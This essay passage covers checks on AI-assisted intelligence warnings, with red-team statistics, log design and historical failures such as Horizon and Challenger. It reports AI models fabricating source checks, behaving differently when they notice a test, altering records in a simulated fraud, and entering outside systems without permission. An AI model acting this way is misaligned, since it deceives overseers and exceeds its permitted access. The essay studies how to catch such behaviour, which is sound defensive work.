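Israel has had a permanent devil's advocate for much longer. After the surprise attack of 1973, the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended one, and military intelligence set up a small "control department". Israelis usually call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for "the opposite seems right". The department has to challenge the assessments of the research division, the main producer of Israeli military intelligence estimates.

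By 2023, the research division and most of Israel's leaders believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a television report that the unit's head disputed this view four times in the weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October.

| Date | What he did |
|---|---|
| 21 September | Sent a written note to senior military and political decision-makers |
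| 26 September | Sent them a second note, and made the same case in a speech at military intelligence's annual assessment session |
| 27 September | Repeated it at a weekly discussion led by the head of military intelligence |

He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. The report relies on a letter he wrote in December, when he had strong reason to stress how clearly he had warned. But the letter includes dates and audiences, so others could contradict him if those details were false.

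The warning was right about the direction of events but vague about the details. As the officer described it, it gave no date and did not mention thousands of fighters crossing the border. Someone who accepted it might have prepared for rockets, since Israel had shifted its intelligence resources to that threat after the fighting of 2021. The officer had challenged the reasoning behind the consensus, as his job required, with an argument about Hamas's political interests, but other people had the evidence about the attack plan.

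Nobody seems to have acted on what he said. Hanauer and Connell (2024) report in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that his department had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, too few to test assessments of all the threats Israel faced. But they doubt that more staff would have helped, because senior officers were so reluctant to believe anything that contradicted their view of Hamas.

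In *"הסערה המושלמת" שהביאה לכישלון המודיעין ב־7 באוקטובר*, an essay on the "perfect storm" behind the failure, Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, writes that it isn't known whether the department disagreed with the division about Gaza. The television report suggests that it did. The two accounts agree on the most important point, that any dissent from the department influenced no one.

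He also describes a missed opportunity about two weeks before the attack, when the general in charge of Israel's Southern Command asked military intelligence to re-examine its assessment of Hamas. The head of the research division's own Palestinian desk did the review and found no reason to change the assessment. If both accounts are right, this happened at about the time the devil's advocate was circulating his notes. The people who had made the original judgement ended up checking it, even though his office existed to provide a second opinion and already held a contrary view.

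The department had lost its standing years earlier. A commentary in the news magazine Al Majalla says, without giving figures, that the department's contrary assessments were rarely right and that senior officials stopped listening. Kuperwasser thinks the department lost standing partly because everyone knew it did not necessarily believe what it argued.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose 5% of the research division's assessments are wrong. If the department objects to every one of them, an objection tells a reader nothing about which 5% to worry about. If it objects only when it is convinced, say to 60% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the right ones, an objection raises the probability that an assessment is wrong from 5% to 24%:

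$$\frac{0.05\times 0.6}{0.05\times 0.6+0.95\times 0.1}=0.24$$

A department that always objects can still make a good argument, but the reader has to recognise it as good, and a minister with dozens of papers to read may judge it by the department's record instead. Even the selective department would be wrong in about three-quarters of its objections. An institution that wants to keep such an office has to accept this record in advance.

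The department was also limited by the information available to it. According to Al Majalla, it used the same intelligence as the research division, and in 2023 that intelligence had large gaps. In *בין שני כישלונות*, Bar-Joseph compares the failures of 1973 and 2023 and concludes that internal checks failed both times, but that a severe failure to collect information occurred only in 2023. Israel relied almost entirely on intercepted communications from Gaza. Military intelligence had stopped recruiting agents there more than a decade earlier, and in 2021 it disbanded its open-source intelligence unit.

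Israel had created other channels for dissent after 1973, and they failed as well. On the Agranat Commission's advice, it let several bodies make their own assessments. Kuperwasser counts at least five with some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza. They used similar information and methods, and all were wrong, as one would expect if their errors were highly correlated. Military intelligence also required anyone who disagreed with the official view to circulate a special document, but nobody did so before 7 October. One sergeant who had studied Hamas's preparations sent a written warning, but only to a small group. Kuperwasser believes the special document would have reached senior officers and required a reply.

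The Cipher Brief quotes a former head of the department as saying that strategic warning should rest on analysis of all sources, not on selected raw reports. Isolated reports about Gaza were easy to dismiss because nobody had combined them into a full assessment. The same rule would help against a false warning, because an analyst who had to show support from every kind of source would find that none of them shows warheads being loaded.

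Even well-supported dissent works only if a leader wants to hear it. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that political leaders' worldviews and priorities explain whether they challenge or ignore the warnings they receive. In Israel, the government's priorities matched the consensus about Hamas. If a government already wanted to strike its neighbour, the warning would likewise match its priorities, and it would not welcome a devil's advocate who said the warning might be false.

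### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Laboratory studies support both those who wanted a devil's advocate in 1974 and those who called the idea artificial. Charles Schwenk combined earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. In a typical experiment, some participants received only an expert's recommendation on a business problem, while others also received a critique of that recommendation. Schwenk found that people made better decisions with the critique. Results were less consistent for dialectical inquiry, in which someone also builds a complete counter-plan on opposite assumptions.

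The benefit seems to come from having a critique at all, but a sincere critic might still do better than an assigned one. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, a 2001 paper by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, compared groups that included a person who really held a minority view with groups in which someone argued that view as a role. Sincere dissent led to more and better ideas than any of the three versions of the role they tried. A companion paper, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, found that listening to an assigned devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the opinion they already held.

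That second finding is worrying for the meeting at step 4, because the advisers could listen to the official sceptic, silently rebut him and become surer of the attack. But Nemeth's team measured people's thoughts and ideas, mostly in short sessions between strangers. A professional who has read the files for a week and reports what he honestly found is closer to a sincere dissenter than to a student with a script, even if dissent is his job.

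Neither line of research measured how often a critic exposes false evidence. Tests of structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step methods agencies teach to counter bias, come a little closer to measuring this. Hanauer and Connell cite a RAND finding that American intelligence reports using such techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes. They think the techniques would have helped Israeli analysts. A broader range is useful but doesn't show that the reports were more accurate.

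The analysis of competing hypotheses is one of the most widely taught techniques. The analyst lists the possible explanations, marks which evidence contradicts each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested it on intelligence analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). Analysts who had just learnt the technique used it to estimate probabilities, and others from the same cohort did the task without it. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group gave slightly more accurate answers. Simple statistics helped far more than the technique, reducing the average error by 61% when the researchers corrected each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaged several analysts' answers.

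Averaging would not remove a falsehood that all the analysts had read, and the competing-hypotheses technique could even make the falsehood more powerful. This is how it would treat the nightly assessment:

| Evidence | If it is only an exercise | If an attack is coming |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour is holding a large exercise | Consistent | Consistent |
| Missile units have left their bases | Consistent | Consistent |
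| Satellites show crews loading warheads | Contradicts | Consistent |

The genuine evidence fits both explanations equally well, so the false item alone eliminates the true explanation. Richards Heuer, the former CIA officer who devised the technique, included a step that would help, in which analysts find the few items that drive their conclusion and ask what would follow if those items were wrong or deceptive. For the table above, this step takes about a minute and leads to the missing image.

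### Red-teaming the AI system

The Dutch military intelligence service has told its devil's advocate to question the data behind its reports as well as the reports themselves. Alexander Claver, who holds the post, describes in an article for Centrum Balticum how the job has changed since 2008. His small team reports directly to the service's director and has full access to information. At first it reviewed finished reports and discussed its criticisms with the analysts responsible. But a critic who reads only the finished report can't tell whether an algorithm has distorted the data behind it, so the team now also examines data inputs, models and algorithms.

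This is the right mandate for the false-warning example, because someone who can inspect the system's inputs can see that no image arrived. But Claver is describing his own office, and he doesn't say how many errors it has found. He also says that some departments came to see the team as management oversight, and that keeping its access to data systems has become a major challenge.

A red team can test the AI system before anyone relies on it. Unlike the analyst who reads the system's reports each morning, the team writes the inputs and so knows the right answer. For example, it could feed the system a practice night's intelligence and cut the connection to the satellite archive halfway through. If the system then describes what the satellites saw, that description is false. The team can repeat the test as often as it likes and count how often this happens.

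The rule of thumb that divides three by the number of clean runs shows how much a clean record proves, and it comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the system deceives in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no deception in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

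$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a system deceives in fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs, a red team needs about 3,000 trials with no deceptive outputs. For 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. One deceptive output among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6 in 1,000. A system that deceived in 1 of every 1,000 outputs would still pass the 3,000-trial test about one time in 20.

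The team also has to recognise deception when it occurs. If graders notice only a share *d* of the deceptive outputs, the bound rises to 3/(*nd*). With *d* at 30%, the team would need 10,000 trials to rule out the same rate. Graders catch nearly all the deception in simple tests such as the broken archive connection, but they would catch much less of it in subtler cases, such as leaving out one inconvenient report among thousands.

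Repeating a few tests many times gives less information than running the same number of different tests. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios with 100 runs each, and the system either always or never deceives in a given scenario. The team then has 30 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of scenarios that produce deception is about 10%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 trials were independent. For real systems, the bound falls between these figures because behaviour varies between runs as well as between scenarios.

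All of this assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which the government will use the system. Crises matter most, but ordinary trials resemble them least. If a red team draws its 3,000 trials at random from past nights, and one night in 1,000 was a crisis, about three of the trials will be crises. Even if all three are clean, the system could still deceive in up to 63% of crises.

Suppose a model deceives in 1 of every 10,000 outputs on ordinary nights and 1 of every 5 in a crisis. A test of 3,000 ordinary nights would find no deception about 74% of the time. The red team could then truthfully report that the model deceives in fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs on nights like those it tested. An adviser who applied that figure to the warning about the neighbour would underestimate the risk of deception by a factor of at least 200.

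The obvious remedy is for a red team to simulate 3,000 crises. This would be worth doing, because a model might respond to missing data, long documents and pressure for an answer in much the same way whether or not a real war was at stake, and a red team can easily reproduce those conditions. But the team can't know how closely its crises resemble a real one. And if it replays a famous crisis from the archives, the model has probably read how that crisis ended.

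The model may also notice that it is in a test, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to in Apollo Research's tests. A red team could discard the trials in which the model mentions this, but it would miss those in which the model noticed the test without mentioning it. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a simulation, its behaviour is little evidence of how it would act in a real crisis, whether the red team runs 3,000 simulations or 30,000.

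Red teams often search for inputs that make a system fail. Such a search can't put an upper bound on the deception rate, because the inputs aren't a random sample. But it can find a particular weakness, which people can guard against without knowing how common it is. If a red team had once seen the system falsely claim to have checked a satellite image while the archive was down, it could tell analysts to ask for the original image whenever the connection fails. On the night of the warning, that instruction would be more useful than an accurate estimate of the deception rate.

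## Audit trails and review after the fact

Asking for the original image is easier if someone can check the audit trail to see whether the AI system ever opened it. In the false-warning example, anyone who compared the audit trail with the sentence about warheads would know the sentence had no basis. But organisations mostly keep audit trails to find out later what went wrong, which is too late after a pre-emptive strike.

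### Three ways a record could prevent harm

A record can prevent harm if someone reads it before acting, if people check more carefully because they expect a later review, or if a reviewer finds an earlier falsehood and the institution corrects the problem before a critical decision.

Reading the record before acting takes the most preparation. The record has to be ready within minutes, and the reader needs access to it, the skill to interpret it and the authority to delay the report. She only has to trace the claims that the conclusion depends on, which might be three of the 40 in a two-page summary. Software could do some of this checking by blocking any sentence about a satellite image unless the log shows that the system opened one. That would stop the system from claiming to have checked an image when it hadn't opened any, but it wouldn't stop a false description of an image it had opened.

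The prospect of review makes an analyst more careful only if she expects someone to examine her work, trace a mistake to her and hold it against her. Few officials can expect an ordinary audit after a nuclear exchange, so this deterrent may be weakest when the stakes are highest. Her extra care also prevents a strike only if it leads her to look for the image before the order goes out.

Reviewing past cases can prevent a catastrophe only if the system has already told a falsehood, a reviewer notices it, a manager acts on it, and the change has time to reach the people who will handle the next crisis. Reviewers can make it more likely that a falsehood is caught before the first critical failure, because they have more time than the original checkers and know what happened next. But they can't help if the system's first falsehood is the one that starts a war.

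Only someone who reads the record in time can stop a single irreversible act. Expecting a review, or learning from an earlier case, can make it more likely that someone will.

### Does accountability make people check?

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability deterred errors by pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could make errors of omission or commission, and the researchers varied how far they held the pilots accountable. Varying accountability made no significant difference to performance. In a later analysis of the same data, however, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability for their performance and their use of the automation were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other information. These pilots also made fewer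 errors.

The second result is weaker evidence than the first. The researchers did not randomly assign the sense of accountability, so conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. They also found the pattern after seeing the main result. Still, the second result fits Skitka's finding that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility made more commission errors.

Other evidence is more favourable to imposed accountability. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had already proposed it as a remedy for that bias after studying two groups. Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, notes that there is little research on accountability and automation, but cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which accountability improved performance. The difference may arise because professional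 pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Intelligence analysts are professionals too, and a notice that "all use of this system is logged" might change their behaviour just as little.

When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An analyst might likewise sincerely tell an inquiry that she had seen the satellite image when she had not. Interviews alone would then support the falsehood, so the reviewer would need a record of what she had opened.

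### What the log must contain

To trace a false sentence back to its origin, a reviewer needs at least six kinds of entry.

| Entry | On the night of the warning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Every item the system received, and the failed request to the archive | Did any evidence support the sentence? |
| Model version | The exact version and settings, not just the product name | Is this the model that the red team tested? |
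| Prompt | The standing instructions, that night's request and any earlier messages | Did someone tell the system to leave out gaps or give a firm answer? |
| Output | The summary exactly as the system produced it | Was the falsehood already there? |
| Edits | Each change to the text, with a name and a time | Did a person add the claim or remove a caveat? |
| Readers | Who opened which version, and when | Who needs the correction? |

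Without the list of readers, a correction may not reach everyone who believed the original, and the falsehood may stay in circulation, as the reports that seemed to confirm Curveball's story did. The list is easy to overlook because it doesn't help explain the error.

The software around the model has to write the log, because the model's own report that it checked an image may be false. The log also has to be stored where the AI system can't change it, since GPT-5.5 altered company records in most runs of the simulated fraud described earlier.

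Even with a complete log, a reviewer would find some deceptions much faster than others. She can discover an invented image with one search, because the log contains no source for it. But if the system did not pass on an informant's report that no warheads had moved, that report would be in the log among thousands of others that the system had properly left out. She would have to know which reports were important before she could notice that this one had been withheld.

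An Australian government report shows what happens without such a trail. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed a welfare compliance system for the employment department, which published the report in July 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, the University of Sydney academic Christopher Rudge first identified false references in the report. The corrected version replaced some invented references with five or more new ones each. Rudge inferred that the original claims were not based on any particular source. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect the report's substance or recommendations.

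The corrected version also added an appendix naming the AI model, GPT-4o, and stating that the tools ran on the department's own cloud account. The appendix doesn't link any sentence to its evidence. A log of the source data and edits could have settled whether Rudge or Deloitte was right.

### Why a rerun may not reproduce the falsehood

Without a saved output, an investigator will naturally ask the system the same question again, but the falsehood may not reappear. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness. Even with that randomness switched off, processing the request alongside different requests from other users can cause small rounding differences that change a word, and possibly everything after it. The developer may also have updated the model without changing the product's name.

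In the nightly assessment, the inputs would probably matter most. The system invented its check when it couldn't reach the archive. If an engineer has restored the connection by morning, the rerun will retrieve an image and describe it correctly. The investigator would need to recreate the broken connection and everything else the system received that night.

Suppose he does this perfectly, and the question is whether the system or the analyst wrote the sentence. He initially thinks the two equally likely. If the system invents such a check with probability *p* in each run under those conditions, the probability that it wrote the sentence after *k* clean reruns is

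$$P(\text{system}\mid k\text{ clean reruns})=\frac{(1-p)^k}{1+(1-p)^k}$$

If *p*, the chance that a rerun repeats the deception, is 5%, three clean reruns lower the probability of deception only from 50% to 46%. Twenty lower it to 26%, and it takes 58 to bring it below 5%. NORAD's investigators faced a similar problem with the fault of November 1979, which they never reproduced exactly. With a saved copy of the output, investigators could settle the question immediately.

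An investigator who stopped after three clean reruns might well conclude that the machine was working and the analyst was lying. Three reruns would be weak evidence for that, but institutions have made worse inferences even when they had more records.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to the British Post Office's branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Horizon was ordinary faulty software, not an AI system capable of deception, but the Post Office similarly had to choose between a machine's output and a person's word.

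Fujitsu's engineers recorded Horizon's faults, and how to deal with them, in a Known Error Log. In *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by subpostmasters, the High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The subpostmasters' lawyers obtained the log only during that case, after the Post Office had resisted disclosing it. Until then, anyone accused had faced a serious disadvantage in court, because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence against it, and the accused did not have that evidence.

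Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. According to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*, he concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that the system was accurate. Williams found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

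That volume covers the human impact and compensation. The rest has been delayed repeatedly. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date and described even that as deeply unlikely. The police are waiting for the final report before recommending any charges. This review has done much to establish the truth, but it came too late to prevent the convictions.

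A calculation with invented figures suggests how managers could have kept their confidence in Horizon while it produced false shortfalls. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week and the software gets one balance in 10,000 wrong. Managers could truthfully call it 99.99% accurate, yet about 62 balances a year would be false. If another 60 show a shortfall because someone stole money, about half of the accusations would be wrong. People could easily make the same mistake with an AI system that rarely deceives, by treating its general accuracy as the probability that a particular disputed sentence is true.

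Subpostmasters also had a strong reason to dispute a false figure, because the Post Office made them pay for it. Many disputed such figures for years without success. A false sentence in a secret intelligence assessment might have no victim able to recognise it before the decision. The neighbouring government would know that its crews weren't loading warheads, but it wouldn't see the report, and the analysts would be unlikely to believe its denial.

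### How long detection took in 2026

Detection can also be slow when an organisation is not resisting the truth. In 2026, OpenAI's models entered outside computer systems without permission at least twice during internal training or evaluation. One system belonged to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

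The Hugging Face dates come mainly from a statement by OpenAI (2026) and from its later timeline, which Willison summarises in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives the date of the event. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the Medicare dates from emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI published its own account in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

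| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian time) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identified its models' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the affected organisation | 20 or 21 July | 10 September |
| First public disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 24 September, by the Australian prime minister |
| OpenAI's own published account | 21 July | 28 September |

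OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face incident to its own models, even though Hugging Face made the incident public during that time. On the day of the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI was affected. The Medicare incident took up to 54 days to discover, and OpenAI then waited another 29 days before telling the agency that runs the portal. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

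The news also moved slowly inside the Australian government. OpenAI's email went to a public mailbox for security tips, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the problem on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. If the email had instead revealed that an intelligence assessment was false, almost three-quarters of the 48 hours in the example would have passed before anyone read it.

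Checking the warning could be much faster than these delays suggest. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, and at first nobody knew there was anything to find. An analyst who wants to know whether the system opened a satellite image on a particular night has one short log to search. The dates are better evidence of how quickly an organisation discovers falsehoods that nobody yet suspects.

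Most worryingly, OpenAI already had a record of the smaller Medicare incident when the Hugging Face incident began 22 days later. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found this record only because the larger incident prompted it to review earlier activity. Reading the record sooner would have given OpenAI a chance to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, though it would also have had to recognise the danger and change its procedures within three weeks.

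The Medicare case eventually led to changes. Australia's government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including mandatory incident reporting, according to Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns*. It also plans to create an AI safety regulator. This is how correction after an earlier case is supposed to work, and it was possible because the incident did relatively little harm. But the government took about five months after the incident to accept the recommendations, and an organisation may have switched to another model by then.

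### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor how the system operates and follow its performance after it goes on sale. Articles 19 and 26 require providers of these systems and organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months would have covered the delay in the Medicare case but not the years that subpostmasters spent looking for evidence.

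For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specify what each log entry must contain, so a provider could comply without recording who read an output or how an analyst edited it. But systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must log the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 14 also generally requires two people to verify such a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Requiring both a record and a check before action would be a sensible model for intelligence warnings.

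These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act would not cover the nightly assessment. Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government that wanted a usable log of how its war warnings came about would have to require itself to keep one.

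## Organisations that had the warning and went ahead

A reviewer who finds a falsehood in the log still has to persuade someone to act on it. In the model of how often an AI must be caught, a catch counts as heeded only if someone does. NASA and the CIA both had staff who noticed a serious problem years before the public heard of it. Both organisations carried on, and investigators later reconstructed why in some detail.

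### How damage to the O-rings became acceptable

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where two rubber O-rings had failed to keep hot gas from escaping. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had originally expected hot gas to touch the rings.

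The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened over the next few years the *normalisation of deviance*, in which an organisation comes to accept anomalies as normal because earlier ones did no harm. The Presidential Commission documented the main steps.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have closed tighter | Thiokol doubted that it mattered. A NASA engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but managers ordered no redesign |
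| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| 1982 | The second ring might not work as a backup | NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived its own rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged rings in two joints on one flight | Managers accepted more erosion, because they calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
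| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, gas got past the first ring in two joints between booster segments | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April to July 1985 | A ring had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup was damaged too | NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight |

Managers had an argument for each of these decisions, so the process is hard to recognise from the inside. When the damage reached almost twice the calculated maximum, Mulloy explained that the calculation assumed the ring had sealed, and this one never had. He blamed a leak test whose pressure was too low to reveal the fault, and the pressure was raised for later flights. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why he had not doubted the analysis of the other joints once the analysis of one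 had been discredited.

The leak test made damage more common because the air pressure blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. At the joints between booster and nozzle, the share of flights with ring problems rose from 12% to 56% when NASA doubled the test pressure, and to 88% when NASA doubled it again. NASA and Thiokol knew this. They preferred a test that damaged the putty to one that might miss a bad seal, but they also got used to seeing damaged rings.

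An intelligence service could follow the same pattern with its AI system. At first, it might treat any invented satellite check as unacceptable. After a few harmless cases, it might accept them in routine summaries because analysts usually catch them. If one then reached a minister, the service might blame an old version of the software.

### The night before the launch

By July 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his company's vice president of engineering in writing that the joint could fail and kill a crew. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA managers that the cold could stiffen the O-rings and cause a disaster. The company's first written recommendation was not to launch below 53°F, but *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F at launch.

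Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the evidence. Thiokol's executives asked for a break, during which one of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then approved the launch. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, says company executives and Marshall's project managers had "rejected calls for a launch delay".

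Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. Their uncertainty would have been enough to stop the launch under the usual burden of proof, but now it counted against them. American analysts reversed the burden in much the same way when they assessed Iraq's weapons.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. They knew of damage at 53°F and also at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant, but they were comparing only the flights that had damage. The Presidential Commission's table covers all of them. On the four earlier flights with joints below 65°F, every one had heat damage in a joint between booster segments. Of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered, only three did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be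 among the seven with damage is

$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{23}{4}}=\frac{35}{8855}\approx 0.4\%$$

The stronger leak test could be an alternative explanation, because all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it. But even among the 15 flights that had the stronger test throughout, the chance is only about 1%.

An institution that records only the falsehoods it catches could make the same mistake. Its list might show that the AI system had invented satellite checks on both quiet and busy nights, so the stakes would seem irrelevant. The institution would have to compare those nights with the honest ones to see, for example, that the system invented a check nearly every time the archive was down.

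According to the Presidential Commission, nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the call. The officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original advice or its engineers' continuing objections. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. On that view, the main failure was poor communication, but the next shuttle disaster, Columbia, gives reason to doubt that better communication would have been enough.

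### Columbia and the same burden of proof

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had come off on most earlier flights that NASA had photographed, although the design did not allow for any debris to hit the shuttle. Because the shuttles had returned safely from those flights, managers treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

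This time senior managers knew about the strike within days. Engineers tried to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but the managers dropped the requests because nobody had established a formal need for them. The investigation board found that the engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. Without that proof, they couldn't get the pictures they needed to produce it.

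An adviser who doubts the nightly assessment could face the same problem. If he has to show that the warning is unreliable before anyone will retrieve the satellite image, he has no way to start making his case.

According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, so the board's agreement with her theory isn't independent confirmation. But the facts about the foam and the refused requests for pictures don't depend on the theory.

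After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the booster joint, which never failed again, and created a new safety office. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew, but within 17 years the lesson about how to treat anomalies had faded. A government might likewise fix the broken archive connection without learning how to handle the next kind of false sentence.

### Reports from agents under Soviet control

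The closest precedent for intermittent deception in intelligence is a set of reports that the CIA passed on between 1986 and 1994. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had begun selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, including the names of the CIA's agents in Moscow. The Soviets executed some of these agents and used others, along with agents of their own, to send the CIA selected information. Much of it was true, because the CIA would soon have stopped believing agents who sent only falsehoods.

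John Deutch, who became director of the CIA in 1995, said in his *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* that year that the agency's own conduct troubled him most. He disclosed that recipients of some of its most sensitive reports had not learnt that the sources were "known or suspected of being controlled" by Soviet or Russian intelligence.

The CIA's rules allowed officers to pass on such material if they clearly described its origin. Risen, in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, gives the numbers that Deutch released in December 1995. The agency had sent out 35 reports from known double agents and 60 from agents it had some suspicions about, all without a proper warning. Three of the 95 went to the president. A month earlier, Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, had put the number that reached presidents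 at 11. Investigators had identified about 900 relevant reports in all, so roughly one in ten lacked a proper warning.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1997) dates the CIA's suspicions about tainted sources to as early as 1986, when the Soviets were arresting and executing the agents Ames had named. In March 1991 the agency's inspector general criticised the Soviet division's defences against enemy spies. The unlabelled reports continued for about three more years.

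The officers responsible mostly seem to have thought they were being useful. Mid-level staff believed they had screened out the false material, and some reportedly feared that a warning would distract readers from information they considered genuine. The Pentagon was pressing for Soviet military secrets. Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, argues that the Soviet division still needed sources and had to produce reports after losing its real agents. People could have acted on any of these motives without wanting to mislead the president.

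A warning label would have mattered a great deal to readers. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then gets a report supporting it from an agent who is right 90% of the time. The claim now looks 90% likely. If the Soviets control the agent and would have him make the claim whether or not it is true, the report is worthless and the probability stays at 50%. If there is a 40% chance that they control him, the probability should be

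$$\frac{0.6\times 0.9+0.4}{(0.6\times 0.9+0.4)+(0.6\times 0.1+0.4)}=\frac{0.94}{1.40}\approx 67\%$$

An officer who leaves out the suspicion therefore makes a 67% claim look like a 90% claim without changing the report. An analyst could do the same to the nightly assessment by removing a note that the AI system had recently invented a source.

The effect on policy is disputed. Specter said the reports had exaggerated Soviet military strength and may have cost billions of dollars in needless weapons. Intelligence officials replied that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon solely because of a spy's information. The Los Angeles Times (1995) quotes other sources who thought it virtually impossible for a small stream of disinformation to have much effect on such a slow system. Early studies by the State and Defense departments found no significant effect on any decision. Risen reports that Deutch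 thought the effect on weapons programmes was either negligible or "measurable, but only on the margin". But Deutch also told Congress that the tainted reports "had a substantial role in shaping the debate", according to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996).

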